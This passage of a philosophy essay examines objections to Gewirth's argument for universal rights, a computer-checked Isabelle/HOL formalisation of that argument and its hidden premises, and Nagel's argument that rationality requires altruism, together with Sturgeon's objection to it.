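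Andrew Chitty, another critic, argued that if Albert claims protection for the sake of his own purposes, extending the claim to other agents may show only that they should have protection so far as *his* purposes require it. Beyleveld replies that this would follow if Albert made the claim for the sake of his needs, but that he makes it because he understands what it is to be an agent. Christine Korsgaard similarly accused Gewirth of assuming that reasons are essentially private, and Beyleveld rejects that charge too. His replies depend on the idea that when Albert understands himself as an agent, he comes to see Brenda's claim as binding on him. But Albert can understand that he is one agent among many and that each of them has to look after herself.

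### Why stop at freedom and well-being?

Williams also asks why the agent should claim a right only to freedom and well-being. The agent needs freedom only because he wants his particular projects to succeed, and he wants just as much that other people not interfere with those projects. If wanting people not to interfere entitles him to forbid it, he should forbid interference with everything he is trying to do. A burglar, for example, would have a right not to be stopped from burgling. Gewirth doesn't want that result, so he can't say that wanting something creates a right to it.

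Beyleveld agrees that this would be absurd, but says Gewirth doesn't rely on wanting. An agent necessarily wants to achieve the purposes she has chosen. She may not want freedom and well-being, because people are often irrational about what they need. But she *ought* to want them, because she needs them whatever her purposes are.

This explains why a right, if there were one, would cover freedom and well-being rather than jewellery, but not why there would be a right at all. A need that comes with every purpose gives me a reason that I can't easily get rid of, but it is still a reason for me and not necessarily for anyone else.

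Williams also denies that wanting something commits a person to thinking it good, because calling it good, even just good for herself, means looking beyond what she wants at the moment. He allows that an agent may have to regard her freedom as good for her. But it would be good without qualification only if it were a good thing that she is a rational agent, and other people have no reason to agree with that.

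Regan questions how general her claim would be. In his example, Zeke's only purpose is to worship the god Baal, and he wants to be free to do so. A defender of Gewirth might tell Zeke that if he had followed Marduk, he would have wanted to be free to worship Marduk. Regan has Zeke answer, "So what?" Zeke agrees that he would have wanted this, but thinks that he would have been wrong and should then have been put to death.

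Regan thinks Gewirth sees a contradiction here because he confuses two claims. Every agent, whatever her purposes are, regards those purposes as good. It doesn't follow that every agent thinks "my purposes are good, whatever they are". Zeke values worshipping Baal because of what he thinks Baal is, not because the purpose is his.

Regan's Zelda is a milder example than the fanatic Zeke. She worships Baal too, but she admits that she may be mistaken, and she wants to be free to turn to Marduk or Ishtar if she changes her mind. She doesn't want to protect her freedom to worship Dagon, because she thinks only a lunatic or a psychopath could do that, and that something would have gone badly wrong with her if she ever did. Her present judgement is fallible, but her future judgement would be too, and she may reasonably trust her present judgement more. Ordinary people have similar attitudes. For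 example, a gambler who asks the casinos to ban her does not want to be free to do whatever she may later choose.

This would be a problem for Gewirth even if needing something did entitle an agent to claim a right to it. Zelda would claim, and so grant to everyone, a right to worship most gods but not Dagon. Other agents would claim different rights, so there would be no single set of rights that every agent had to accept. Regan thinks Gewirth can avoid this only by assuming that the agent wants to be free to pursue her future projects, whatever they turn out to be. He says many contemporary liberals would welcome that assumption, but it isn't true of many actual people.

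### Refusing to make a rule

According to Gewirth's indirect proof, an agent must either hold that other people ought not to interfere with her or admit that they may. Williams thinks she can reject both options by making no rule at all. In a legal system, not forbidding something can amount to permitting it, but where there is no law, nobody has permitted anything. Other people "may" interfere with her only in the sense that nothing forbids it, and whether they succeed depends partly on what she does about it. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down: "I defend against him not my right, but myself."

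Golding had raised a similar objection, which Gewirth called "a very acute point". Gewirth answered with the example of the burning house, which was meant to show that no agent can do without "ought". Williams's agent, however, does use "ought" about herself. She thinks she ought to climb out of the window, and that if a man is blocking it she ought to push him aside, but she makes no rule about what he ought to do.

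In his reply to Williams, the "Argument from Attitudinal Consistency", Beyleveld considers four views an agent might take of interference that she doesn't want: that it is required, permitted, forbidden, or neither permitted nor forbidden. If it were required or permitted, she would have to put up with it. If it were neither permitted nor forbidden, she would be free to oppose it or not. But an agent must oppose interference that she doesn't want, so Beyleveld concludes that she must regard it as forbidden.

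This assumes that her opposition must come from a view about what is permitted, but it could come from prudence. No law requires me to eat, but I don't conclude that starving would be fine, because hunger still gives me a reason to eat. Similarly, Albert can think both that no rule applies to Brenda's shot and that he must do everything he can to prevent it.

Beyleveld might say that "forbidden" covers whatever an agent must rule out from her own practical standpoint, even if her reasons are prudential. Albert would then have to call Brenda's shot forbidden, but only in the sense that he must rule it out given his own purposes. Brenda must rule out his shot in the same sense, but her having to do so gives him no reason not to fire.

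Beyleveld also draws on his fallback argument that anyone who believes in treating all agents impartially must grant them rights. He says this belief could not lead Albert to grant Brenda rights unless Albert's commitment to defending himself already amounted to claiming a right. But the commitment may amount to claiming a right only because Albert believes in impartiality. If I promise to treat my neighbour's wishes as orders, her wish for quiet obliges me to turn the music off, but it doesn't follow that her wishes were orders before I promised.

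### Does prudence lead to the generic agent?

Bauhn thinks many critics misunderstand the role of prudence in Gewirth's argument. He follows Aristotle, for whom a prudent person thinks about what makes for a good life in general, as well as about particular things like health. If she wants to climb the Matterhorn, she may need a personal trainer, but she doesn't claim a right to one. Because she expects her purposes to change, she comes to see herself as what Bauhn calls a generic agent, someone who wants to succeed in her actions generally. He says a generic agent must claim rights to freedom and well-being and accept that every agent has them.

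Bauhn uses this idea to answer several critics. Adina Schwartz objected that an agent who doesn't want others to succeed can demand rights for herself and refuse them to everyone else. Bauhn replies that she claims them as a generic agent, so she can't refuse them to any other agent. Christopher McMahon found it "mysterious" how an agent's judgement that her freedom is good for her could give other people a reason to protect it. Bauhn answers that the other people must each come to see themselves as generic agents, and will then find that they have duties as well as rights, so her judgement isn't supposed to give them the reason.

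But "generic agent" can mean either myself, whatever my purposes turn out to be, or any agent at all. Thinking ahead leads me only to the first idea. A woman of thirty who pays into a pension is providing for a future self whose tastes and plans she can't predict, but prudence doesn't require her to pay into a stranger's pension. Bauhn needs the second idea, because he wants her to identify with the interests of "an agent qua agent". He admits that prudent people may take an interest in other people's projects only to manipulate or coerce them. Kant's steward, who embezzles whenever it is safe, might plan for his old age as carefully as anyone.

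Williams objected to a similar move in Kantian arguments. He said that what a person should reasonably do as a rational agent is different from what he would reasonably do if he were "a rational agent and no more". Nobody is only a rational agent. Unless a powerful man already cares about being fair, he will see no reason to choose rules as if he lacked his advantages. Gewirth later replied, in a passage Bauhn quotes, that his argument takes people as they are, including their differences and their attachments to communities, and focuses on the features that make them all agents. This answers the charge that his agents are unreal, but the powerful man can admit that he shares those features with everyone else and still ask why he should ignore his advantages when he decides what to do.

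### The missing premise

The gap would close if an agent's necessary commitments were universal in the strong sense. Beyleveld calls such commitments "collectively universal", and the short version of his argument already depended on this premise. It means that if another agent must defend her freedom and well-being, I must treat her need to do so as a limit on what I may do to her. Albert and Brenda would then both have a reason to lower their rifles.

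Williams describes another assumption that would make the argument work. The agent would think of herself as both a lawmaker and a citizen in an imaginary republic where nobody has power over anyone else, and ask which laws everyone there could accept. He thinks this may be a good test of justice for people who already care about justice, but that anyone else would find it a highly unreasonable way to decide what to do.

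Beyleveld holds that his premise is a necessary truth, which would mean that an amoralist couldn't consistently deny it. But his arguments don't show that she would contradict herself by denying it. She can admit that she needs freedom and well-being simply because she is an agent, and that every other agent is in the same position and is equally rational in defending herself. She can still act, plan and choose sensible means to her ends without granting the premise.

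An amoralist who refuses to claim a right can no longer sincerely complain that anyone has wronged her. Suppose that a second thief robs the burglar on his way home. The burglar can be furious, chase the man and take the jewellery back without claiming a right. But if he shouts that nobody has the right to knock him down, and means it, he has claimed one. If his best ground for it is that he is a person with purposes, Williams's concession applies and he must grant the same right to the woman he has just robbed. Most people sincerely make such claims, so Gewirth's argument has some force against them, though an amoralist can avoid it by never doing so.

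## What did checking Gewirth's argument by computer show?

If Gewirth's argument relies on a premise that he never stated, translating the argument into a language that a computer can check should expose that premise. Two researchers at the Free University of Berlin, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, translated it in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018). A program called Isabelle/HOL accepted the resulting proof, but they had to supply several premises that Gewirth had left out. One of these takes the argument from need to right, the step that Williams rejects. They weren't trying to defend Gewirth. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) explains that they wanted a difficult theory on which to try out their methods.

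### Proof assistants, "ought" and "I"

Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant. The user types in definitions, axioms (statements taken for granted) and a proof, and the program checks that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. It can also search for missing steps. The program treats "freedom and well-being" only as a label for a property, and it can use nothing about that property except what the axioms supply. It can check the whole Gewirth proof on an ordinary laptop in under a second.

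A companion program, Nitpick, looks for a model, a small imaginary situation in which all the axioms are true together. If it finds one, the axioms don't contradict each other. This matters because any conclusion follows from contradictory axioms.

Ordinary logic has no rules for "ought". *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) gives the example of inferring "you are permitted to submit the assignment" from "you are obliged to submit the assignment". The inference seems obvious, but it isn't valid in ordinary logic without an added axiom. Deontic logic has rules for obligation and permission built in.

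The simplest deontic logic fails when someone breaks a rule. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) tested it on data protection rules. A company must process personal data lawfully, keep data it has processed lawfully and erase data it has processed unlawfully. When they added that the company had processed a man's data unlawfully, the rules became contradictory, and from the contradiction the program proved that someone ought to kill a woman called Mary. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller avoided this problem by using José Carmo and Andrew Jones's logic, which has conditional obligations of the form "A ought to be the case, given B".

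To express Gewirth's claim that an agent must accept certain judgements from her own standpoint, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used the philosopher David Kaplan's logic of words like "I" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who is speaking and when. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. Kaplan's logic therefore allows a kind of necessity that means being true in every context of speech, and they took this to be what Gewirth meant by "dialectically necessary". Their contexts contain only a speaker and a possible world. They left out tense, as *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations* mentions, so their version handles "I" but not "now".

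### The axioms

The formal theory has two main definitions. An agent is someone who acts on some purpose, and a person has a right to something if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with her having it. The axioms connect these ideas, and the table applies them to Albert, one of the two soldiers in the wood.

| Axiom | What it means for Albert | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agency is essential | If he is an agent from one standpoint, he is an agent from every standpoint | Added |
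| Purposes are good | If he acts on a purpose, it is good for him | Gewirth |
| Means are good | If a purpose is good for him and he needs something for it, having that thing is good for him | Gewirth |
| Necessary goods ought to exist | If something is possible, it ought to be the case, given that it is necessarily good for him | Added |
| Freedom and well-being are generic | He needs them for every purpose | Gewirth |
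| Freedom and well-being are contingent | He can have them and he can lack them | Gewirth, as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller read him |
| "Ought" implies "ought to be able" | If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible | Added, following a passage in *Reason and Morality* |
| Interference is impossibility | Somebody interferes with his having something exactly when he can't have it | Added |

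In Carmo and Jones's logic, nothing can be obligatory if it is impossible or bound to happen. The theory therefore needs the axiom about contingency, and the proof doesn't cover an agent who could never lose her freedom and well-being. Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can" already follows in this logic, but Fuenmayor and Benzmüller needed the stronger principle that what ought to be the case *ought* to be possible. They call the axiom about necessary goods "the weakest implicit premise we could come up with so far".

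### The proof

Spoken by Albert, the proof goes like this:

1. I act on purpose E.
2. So E is good for me.
3. I need freedom and well-being for every purpose.
4. So it is good for me to have them, and this is true in every context, which makes them necessarily good for me.
5. So it ought to be the case that I have them.
6. So it ought to be possible for me to have them.
7. So it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with my having them.
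8. So, by definition, I have a right to them.
9. I could have been any agent with any purpose, so every agent has this right.

The 2018 version proved only that each agent has the right from her own standpoint. Albert and Brenda could each truly say "I have a right", but it didn't prove that Brenda has one from Albert's standpoint. In April 2019 Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a stronger theorem, that every agent has the right from every standpoint. Its proof is almost identical to the earlier one, with "any individual" in place of "me".

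They point out that they generalised from "I" to everyone by logic alone, as Gewirth required. But this was easy because the axiom about necessary goods already covers everyone. It implies that, from Albert's standpoint, whatever is necessarily good for Brenda ought to be the case too. If Albert agrees with Williams, he would not accept this.

### Is the goodness axiom true?

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All fish can fly, and a trout is a fish, so a trout can fly" is valid. Isabelle can check that a proof is valid, but not that its axioms are true. Logicians have used it to check versions of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, most recently in *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), and an atheist can accept that the argument is valid but reject one of its axioms. In *Safety without alignment* (2023), Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori hope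 to use Gewirth's argument to make AI systems safe, and they treat its formalisation as done. They also compare proofs about disputed moral questions to proofs in mathematics, which hold relative to chosen axioms.

The axiom to doubt in the Gewirth proof is the one about necessary goods. In the formal language, something is always good for a particular person, such as Albert, but there is no way to write that something ought to be the case by the standard of Albert's purposes. The language therefore has only one sentence for both meanings of Albert's "Brenda ought not to shoot me", the prudential one and the one that binds her, and the proof moves from the first to the second without a visible step. Making Albert the speaker doesn't help, because the context determines only who "I" is and which world he is in, and the rule for what ought to be the case is the same for every speaker.

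You can see the meaning shift in the comments in *Theory GewirthArgument*, the file that contains the proof. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say the axiom gives rise to an "instrumental" obligation, and they gloss one line of the proof as "I ought to pursue my FWB" (freedom and well-being), on condition that I consider it a necessary good. They gloss the next line as an "(other-directed) obligation". In both formulas, the content of the obligation is just that the speaker has freedom and well-being.

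The theory also needs this axiom, because the others can't prove that anyone has a right. They are all true in a world where people have purposes and need freedom and well-being to achieve them, but where nothing ought to be the case. Even the axiom about "ought to be able" is true there, since there are no obligations for it to apply to. An amoralist can accept all these other axioms and say that she lives in such a world.

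The interference axiom is also odd. It works in both directions, so if an earthquake makes it impossible for Albert to survive, somebody must be interfering with his survival. This is probably careless drafting. The proof could do without the half of the axiom that produces this result if Fuenmayor and Benzmüller assumed instead that people are able to interfere.

### The proof doesn't use the fact that Albert acts

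A more surprising problem, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller don't mention, is that the premise "I act on purpose E" isn't needed to establish the right. To show that freedom and well-being are necessarily good for Albert, the proof needs some purpose that is necessarily good for him. That there is such a purpose follows from the axiom about necessary goods, the axiom that he can have freedom and well-being, and a rule of Carmo and Jones's logic, not from his acting on E.

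By that rule, "A ought to be the case, given B" is true only if A and B are true together in at least one possible world. The axiom applies to anything possible, such as Albert's having a headache. It implies that he ought to have a headache, given that a headache is necessarily good for him. So there is a world in which a headache is necessarily good for him. "Necessarily good" means good in every context, and whether something is good in every context doesn't vary from world to world. A headache is therefore necessarily good for him in this world too.

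By the same reasoning, everything that is possible is good for everyone, and anything that is possible but not necessary ought to happen. This includes Albert's losing his freedom and well-being, and somebody's interfering with them. The axioms are still consistent, because this logic allows the same thing to be both what ought to happen and what ought not to. But they imply both that somebody ought to interfere with Albert and that nobody ought to, whether or not he ever acts.

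Rewriting the axiom as an ordinary "if" statement repairs the fault. The new axiom is that if something is necessarily good for an agent, and could happen but need not, then it ought to happen. The proof can then start from Albert's action. Because he is an agent from every standpoint, he has some purpose from every standpoint, that purpose is good for him, and he needs freedom and well-being to achieve it. The remaining steps hold as before, and it no longer follows that anyone ought to interfere with him. The repaired axiom is also easier to assess, because it makes explicit the claim that what is necessarily good for one person ought to be the case, which Williams denies.

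### Checking the axioms with one person

When Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked the full set of axioms for consistency, they used Nitpick to look for a model with two possible worlds, one context and one individual. They then added an example with two speakers, X and Y, in which Y accepts that nobody ought to interfere with X's freedom and well-being. They checked this with one individual too, so X and Y are the same person in the model Nitpick found. The 2026 build of *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* has the same axioms and the same check.

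Adding people wouldn't by itself make the axioms contradictory, because the model could contain exact copies of the first person. But exact copies never want different things or get in each other's way, and a lone individual can interfere only with himself. The check therefore doesn't test the situation the argument is about, in which one agent's purposes threaten another's freedom or life.

Even adding the premise that Albert can survive only if Brenda dies need not produce a contradiction. It would follow that Albert ought to survive and that Brenda ought to survive, but Carmo and Jones's logic combines two obligations into one only when it is possible to fulfil both. Both soldiers would have a right to life, and neither could work out from the theory whether to fire.

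Nobody seems to have published a version with several distinct agents, and no other researchers seem to have formalised Gewirth's argument since. Work on other philosophers has continued. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026), for example, formalises part of Spinoza's *Ethics* in a different proof assistant. It shows that some of Spinoza's propositions don't follow from his axioms by using counter-models, situations where the axioms are true and a proposition is false. Someone could test each step of Gewirth's argument in the same way.

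Benzmüller and colleagues suggest remodelling the argument in STIT ("seeing to it that"), a logic of agency. STIT can express "Albert ought to see to it that he survives" and "Brenda ought to see to it that Albert survives" as separate statements, and a program could check whether the first implies the second. However, the version of STIT that one of their students tried needs infinite models, and Isabelle's model finders search only finite ones.

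## Does seeing oneself as one person among others require altruism?

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add to Gewirth's proof the axiom that whatever is necessarily good for one person ought to be the case. Thomas Nagel had argued for something similar in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), eight years before Gewirth's *Reason and Morality*. He claimed that a reason for me to want something for myself is acceptable only if other people also have a reason to want it for me. He thought that someone who denies this can't fully see herself as one person among others who are just as real.

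An act is altruistic in Nagel's sense, however small it is, if the agent does it merely because she believes it will benefit someone else or keep him from harm. His examples, which the philosopher Adrian Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, include telling someone that he has a flat tyre or that there is a wasp on his hamburger. Nagel tried to show that the principles behind such acts are as hard to escape as the laws of logic.

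Alan Thomas (2008) classes Nagel's argument as a transcendental one that starts from the fact that people can reason about what to do. Gewirth universalises a claim that an agent makes on other people, whereas Nagel begins with a person looking after her own future.

### Firewood in September

Suppose a woman who is warm in September orders firewood for January. A follower of Hume will say that she must have a present desire to be warm in winter. Nagel agrees that she has one, but he distinguishes between two kinds of desire. Unmotivated desires, such as hunger, just come over us, while we have motivated desires because of something else, such as reasoning. The woman wants to be warm in January because she realises that she will be cold. That realisation explains both the desire and the order for firewood, so the desire doesn't give her the reason to place the order.

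If a person's reason to provide for a future need depended on a present desire, a woman who lacked that desire would have no reason to order wood now, even if she knew that she would be freezing in January and would then have every reason to want some. Nagel concludes that a future need can give a person a reason now that does not depend on a present desire.

He explains this by distinguishing dated reasons, which apply only when their time comes, from timeless ones. Suppose the woman recognised only dated reasons. In January she would think "I have a reason to get warm" and light the stove. According to Piper, Nagel splits a judgement like this into a tenseless judgement, that she has a reason to get warm in January, and a statement that it is now January. The woman can make the tenseless judgement in September too, but with only dated reasons it wouldn't move her to do anything, and the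 cold would matter to her only once it came. Nagel thinks that a person who regards all the times of her life as equally real can't treat her needs this way.

This doesn't mean that she must serve whatever desires she will have later. Nagel's argument covers only future reasons, and Regan's Zelda doesn't think she could ever have a good reason to worship Dagon.

### What makes a reason agent-relative

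Nagel needed a precise account of what a reason is to extend the argument from times to persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives his formula. A reason is a predicate R, meaning a description that an act or event may fit. For any person p and any event A, if R is true of A, then p has a prima facie reason to promote A, which other reasons may outweigh. Promoting an event roughly means helping to bring it about, and doing an act counts as promoting it.

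Suppose that I have a reason to phone a friend because it would make her happy. The predicate might be "A will make someone happy". In that case I would have just as much reason to phone a stranger if it made him equally happy. Or the predicate might be "A will make p's friend happy", which refers to p, the person who has the reason. Nagel called reasons of this second kind subjective and all others objective, but he later adopted Derek Parfit's terms, agent-relative and agent-neutral.

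Agent-relative reasons can apply to everyone. The principle "Each person has a reason to promote her own happiness" is fully general, but it gives me no reason to promote yours. Gewirth's universalisation faced this difficulty in the example of the two soldiers in the wood. Nagel tried to show that nobody can consistently rely on agent-relative reasons alone.

### A heel above T. N.'s toes

In an example of Nagel's that Piper quotes, a man is about to step on T. N.'s gouty toes. If T. N. notices, he will think "I have a reason to move my foot". He can also consider the situation from what Nagel calls the impersonal standpoint, a view of the world that leaves out which person he is. From that standpoint he judges that "T. N. has a reason to move his foot". To return to the personal judgement, he has to add what Nagel calls the basic personal premise, "I am T. N."

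The personal judgement has what Nagel calls motivational content. When T. N. makes this judgement, he accepts a justification for doing or wanting something, and this is enough to explain why he moves his foot. Nagel asks whether the impersonal judgement also has this content, or whether the content appears only when T. N. adds that he is T. N.

Suppose first that the reason is agent-relative, so that the predicate is "A will spare p's toes". Imagine that T. N. is watching the scene on a security screen and hasn't realised that he is the man in the picture. He can agree that the man on the screen has a reason to move his foot, but this doesn't justify T. N. in wanting the foot moved. When he recognises his own shoes, he gains a reason to care, although he has learned nothing new about the toes, the gout or the heel.

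Now suppose the reason is agent-neutral, and its predicate is "A will spare someone's toes". T. N. is then justified in wanting the heel to land elsewhere even before he recognises the shoes as his own. A bystander has a reason to shout, and the man whose heel it is has a reason to put it down somewhere else.

Nagel thinks that a person who accepts only agent-relative reasons suffers from "dissociation". When she thinks of herself as simply someone, she can't make the same judgement about herself that she makes in the first person, with the same motivating force. He regards this as a practical form of solipsism, the belief that no mind exists except one's own. A practical solipsist may say that other people exist, but she treats herself as more real than they are when she decides what to do.

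*The Reasons We Can Share* (Korsgaard 1993) summarises another of Nagel's arguments, which appeals to resentment. If I am tormenting a stranger, you might ask how I would like it if someone did that to me. I would not only dislike it but also resent it, and in resenting it I would be thinking that my dislike gave my tormentor a reason to stop. To him I am just some person or other, so I expect him to respond to my reason simply because it is a person's reason. I must therefore expect the same of myself when someone else is suffering.

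This is persuasive if you resent being hurt. But an amoralist might feel only pain and anger, and pull her foot away without thinking that the man owed her any consideration. She would then have made no judgement that she had to extend to others.

### Sturgeon's objection

Nicholas Sturgeon criticised the argument in *Altruism, Solipsism, and the Objectivity of Reasons* (1974). As William Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, reports the objection, Nagel needs two assumptions that he doesn't state in order to show that agent-relative reasons lose their force from the impersonal standpoint:

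1. A judgement can motivate someone only if he recognises that it is about what he himself has reason to do or want, or that it implies such a judgement when he combines it with his other beliefs.
2. Someone who takes up the impersonal standpoint must ignore everything he knows about which person he is.

Sturgeon uses a baseball example to show why the second assumption is needed. A player may judge, in impersonal terms, that the runner on first base has a reason to try to steal second. If the player knows that he is the runner, this judgement can motivate him, even if the reason is agent-relative. Nagel can deny this only by making the player disregard the fact that he is the runner. The first assumption then explains why the judgement no longer motivates him.

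But if both assumptions are true, no impersonal judgement can motivate anyone. A person can be moved by such a judgement only if he recognises that it applies to him, and he has set aside the knowledge he needs to recognise this. So agent-neutral reasons fail Nagel's test along with agent-relative ones, and if failing it makes a person a solipsist, altruists are solipsists too.

Nagel might reply that the second assumption is too strict. If everyone has a reason to spare T. N.'s toes, then I have one whoever I am, and I can work this out knowing only that I am someone. If the reason were agent-relative, I would need to know that I am T. N. to work out that I have it. This seems to be a real difference between the two kinds of reason.

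However, needing to know who you are before you can act isn't solipsism. A hiker has to find her own position on a map before she can use it, but she doesn't conclude that her position is more real than the rest of the valley. Similarly, an egoist can believe that everyone's pain is as real as hers and that each person has an equally good reason to avoid his own. She needs to know which person she is to know which of these reasons is hers. This may make her selfish without making her mistaken about what other people are like.

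A similar reply threatens the argument about prudence. A woman with only dated reasons could agree that January is as real as September, but say that she needs to know which month it is now before she can tell what she has reason to do. This sounds much sillier than the egoist's reply, probably because the woman who neglects to order wood in September is the same woman who will be cold in January. That identity supports prudence, but it is missing when one person neglects another.

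The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Nagel rejected his own argument because of Sturgeon's paper, and that philosophers widely regard the argument as a failure.

### What Nagel gave up

The conclusion was also hard to accept. Piper argues that if judging that I have an agent-neutral reason always means accepting a justification for acting on it, it is difficult to see how my agent-relative reasons could ever outweigh it. Since I can nearly always find an agent-neutral reason to help someone, reason would then require me to be altruistic all the time.

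Nagel weakened the conclusion in a later postscript to the book, which Korsgaard quotes. He no longer held that agent-relative reasons are legitimate only if they derive from agent-neutral ones. He now thought the argument showed that every agent-relative reason has a corresponding agent-neutral one, and that the agent-relative reason might keep some force of its own. T. N. could then have a special reason to protect his toes, while everyone else would have some reason to protect them too.

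Nagel soon gave up this weaker claim as well. In his 1979 Oxford lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*, he says that if he has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop, but if he badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, other people have little reason to care whether he practises. The headache is bad whatever his values are, whereas playing the piano well matters only from the perspective of someone who has adopted that ambition. Roughly, he thinks the desires we can't help having give everyone reasons, while the desires we adopt give reasons mainly to ourselves.

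By the time of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel recognised three kinds of agent-relative reason, which Korsgaard lists. Reasons of autonomy come from a person's own projects. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to do it, but other people needn't help. Reasons of obligation come from close relationships, such as being someone's parent. Deontological reasons are reasons not to do certain things to people, even when the results would be good.

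In the 1979 lectures, Nagel illustrates deontological reasons with a car accident on a lonely road at night. Your friends are badly injured, and the only car nearby belongs to an old woman who has locked herself in her bathroom out of fear of you. You might get her to tell you where the keys are by twisting her small grandchild's arm. A sore arm is much less bad than your friends not getting to a hospital, but most people feel a strong reason not to twist it. That reason can't be just a reason to want fewer twisted arms, because you wouldn't have to give up a comparable benefit to stop somebody else from twisting a child's arm. Nagel admitted that such reasons are puzzling and that he wasn't sure they exist.

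Korsgaard thinks Nagel changed his mind mainly because of a kind of criticism that Bernard Williams had made of utilitarianism, that a fully impartial morality leaves people too little room for the commitments that make their lives their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Sturgeon instead. Both may be right, since Sturgeon attacked the proof itself and Williams gave people a reason to welcome its failure.

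Nagel kept a good deal of his earlier view. He held that if you and a stranger are both injured and you have one dose of painkiller, you should give it to the stranger if his pain is much worse than yours. He also thought that if anything has agent-neutral value, then health, food, life, and the freedom and means to lead one's life do. These goods are very close to Gewirth's freedom and well-being, but Nagel doesn't derive their value from anything an agent must claim for herself.

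Nagel also stopped trying to show that the egoist is inconsistent. Hume imagined a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Nagel says this man may not be contradicting himself but is still unreasonable, "to put it mildly". He thinks logic alone can't settle such questions, and that we should accept the most believable account of our reasons.

Nagel's argument about pain therefore appeals to what is believable. If pain were bad only for the person who has it, he says, I would have a reason to take an aspirin for my headache, but there would be "no reason for me to have an aspirin". He finds this very peculiar. He then imagines a patient in a burns ward who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, but asks why his neighbour's groans should give him any reason to want one for the neighbour. Nagel calls the question crazy,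 because the neighbour's pain is just as awful and that gives the patient a reason to want it relieved.

The aspirin case is less peculiar than it sounds. Someone bidding for a painting has a reason to buy it, even if it doesn't matter impersonally who gets it, and Nagel accepts much the same thing about the pianist. So he needs pain to be different, and he admits that he finds this self-evident and has trouble finding anything more certain to support it. The burns ward is much more convincing. Most people who imagine lying there will agree that the neighbour's pain is bad, and not just for the neighbour, but they agree because they already care about other people's pain. An amoralist might ask the patient's question seriously, and Nagel can call her unreasonable but can't show that she contradicts herself.

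Rachels (2002) examined several Nagelian arguments against egoism and concluded that all but one "fail utterly". The exception appeals to introspection. When I am in pain, I seem to find a reason to end it that has nothing to do with its being mine. Rachels thinks this gives some grounds for rejecting egoism. The grounds are fairly weak, though. People in pain seldom think about whose pain it is, but that doesn't show that whose pain it is makes no difference to their reason to end it.

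### An attempt to revive the argument

William Thomas, an undergraduate at Cambridge, thinks that Nagel's original conclusion was right and that a better account of the impersonal standpoint can support it. He asks us to imagine an impersonal observer who knows every fact about the world, including exactly what each person's experience is like, and who controls what everybody does. This observer would have no reason to make person A act for A's own benefit when this harms person B, because it knows that B's experiences are just as real as A's.

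Now suppose that the observer becomes A. William Thomas argues that it gains no new information, although it seems to learn "I am A", which might give it a reason to put A first. The observer already knew that A feels like A and thinks of A's happiness as "mine", and that B does the same with B's. Being A determines which body the observer can move, and so which actions it can take, but Thomas thinks it can't provide a reason to favour A. There would be a reason if only A's experiences were real, which is why he thinks that self-interested reasons imply solipsism. This version doesn't require anyone to forget who he is, so Sturgeon's objection doesn't apply directly.

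William Thomas says that the observer would promote everyone's interests equally because it has no reason to do otherwise, but he concedes that nothing in the argument so far commits it to promoting interests at all. An observer that let everybody starve would be just as impartial, and so would one that made each person look after herself, since neither favours one person over another.

The argument also assumes that becoming A can give the observer a new reason only by giving it new information. An egoist can deny this. She thinks that A has a reason to relieve A's own pain, and that the observer could have known this all along. When the observer becomes A, it acquires the reason because it is now the person the reason applies to. Reasons often change in this way. A woman may know everything about a treasurer's duties before her club elects her, and she then acquires those duties because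 she is now the treasurer, not because she has learned more about them.

In *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism* (2005), Brian Powell argues that Nagel's argument fails and that any argument of its kind must fail, so he would not have expected the revival to succeed. The examples here suggest one reason to think so. Such arguments rely on facts about other people, such as that they exist, suffer and have reasons to avoid suffering. An egoist can accept all these facts and still say that those reasons are other people's and not hers. Ruling out that reply would take a further premise about whose reasons should count for whom, which she could reject without denying that other people are real.

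Some philosophers still defend the connection between altruism and rationality. Rego's (2023) doctoral thesis at the University of Lisbon, *Altruísmo e Racionalidade Prática na Filosofia de Thomas Nagel*, treats altruism as a rational condition of action, but Rego doesn't think the personal and impersonal standpoints have to merge. This view is closer to Nagel's later view than to his 1970 argument.

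### Helping without a prior desire to help

Nagel makes a stronger case that altruism is possible, which is all his title claims. He argues that one person's interest can directly influence another person's actions by giving them a reason to act. Many people believe instead that when I help someone, I must be acting on some desire or interest of my own. If I see a wasp land on your hamburger and warn you, I do want you not to be stung, since that is what I am trying to prevent. But I needn't have had any desire concerning you a moment earlier. I may want to prevent the sting because I have seen that you are about to be stung, just as the woman in September wanted firewood because she saw that she would be cold.

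Nagel says that altruistic principles express a person's conception of herself as one among many. Piper, who admires Nagel's book, thinks he doesn't explain how this conception can cause a person to act. A Humean can therefore say that it motivates only people who already have an unmotivated desire to see themselves that way.

Piper also thinks that altruism and the self-conception can each occur without the other. A person might reject solipsism because she feels strong sympathy for others, without ever thinking of herself impersonally as "someone". A person who sees that others are as real as she is may find their needs overwhelming and withdraw. Even when someone judges impersonally that help is justified, she must still accept this as a justification for acting herself, and whether she does is a contingent fact about her psychology. So Nagel hasn't shown that people can act without some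 present mental event that moves them.

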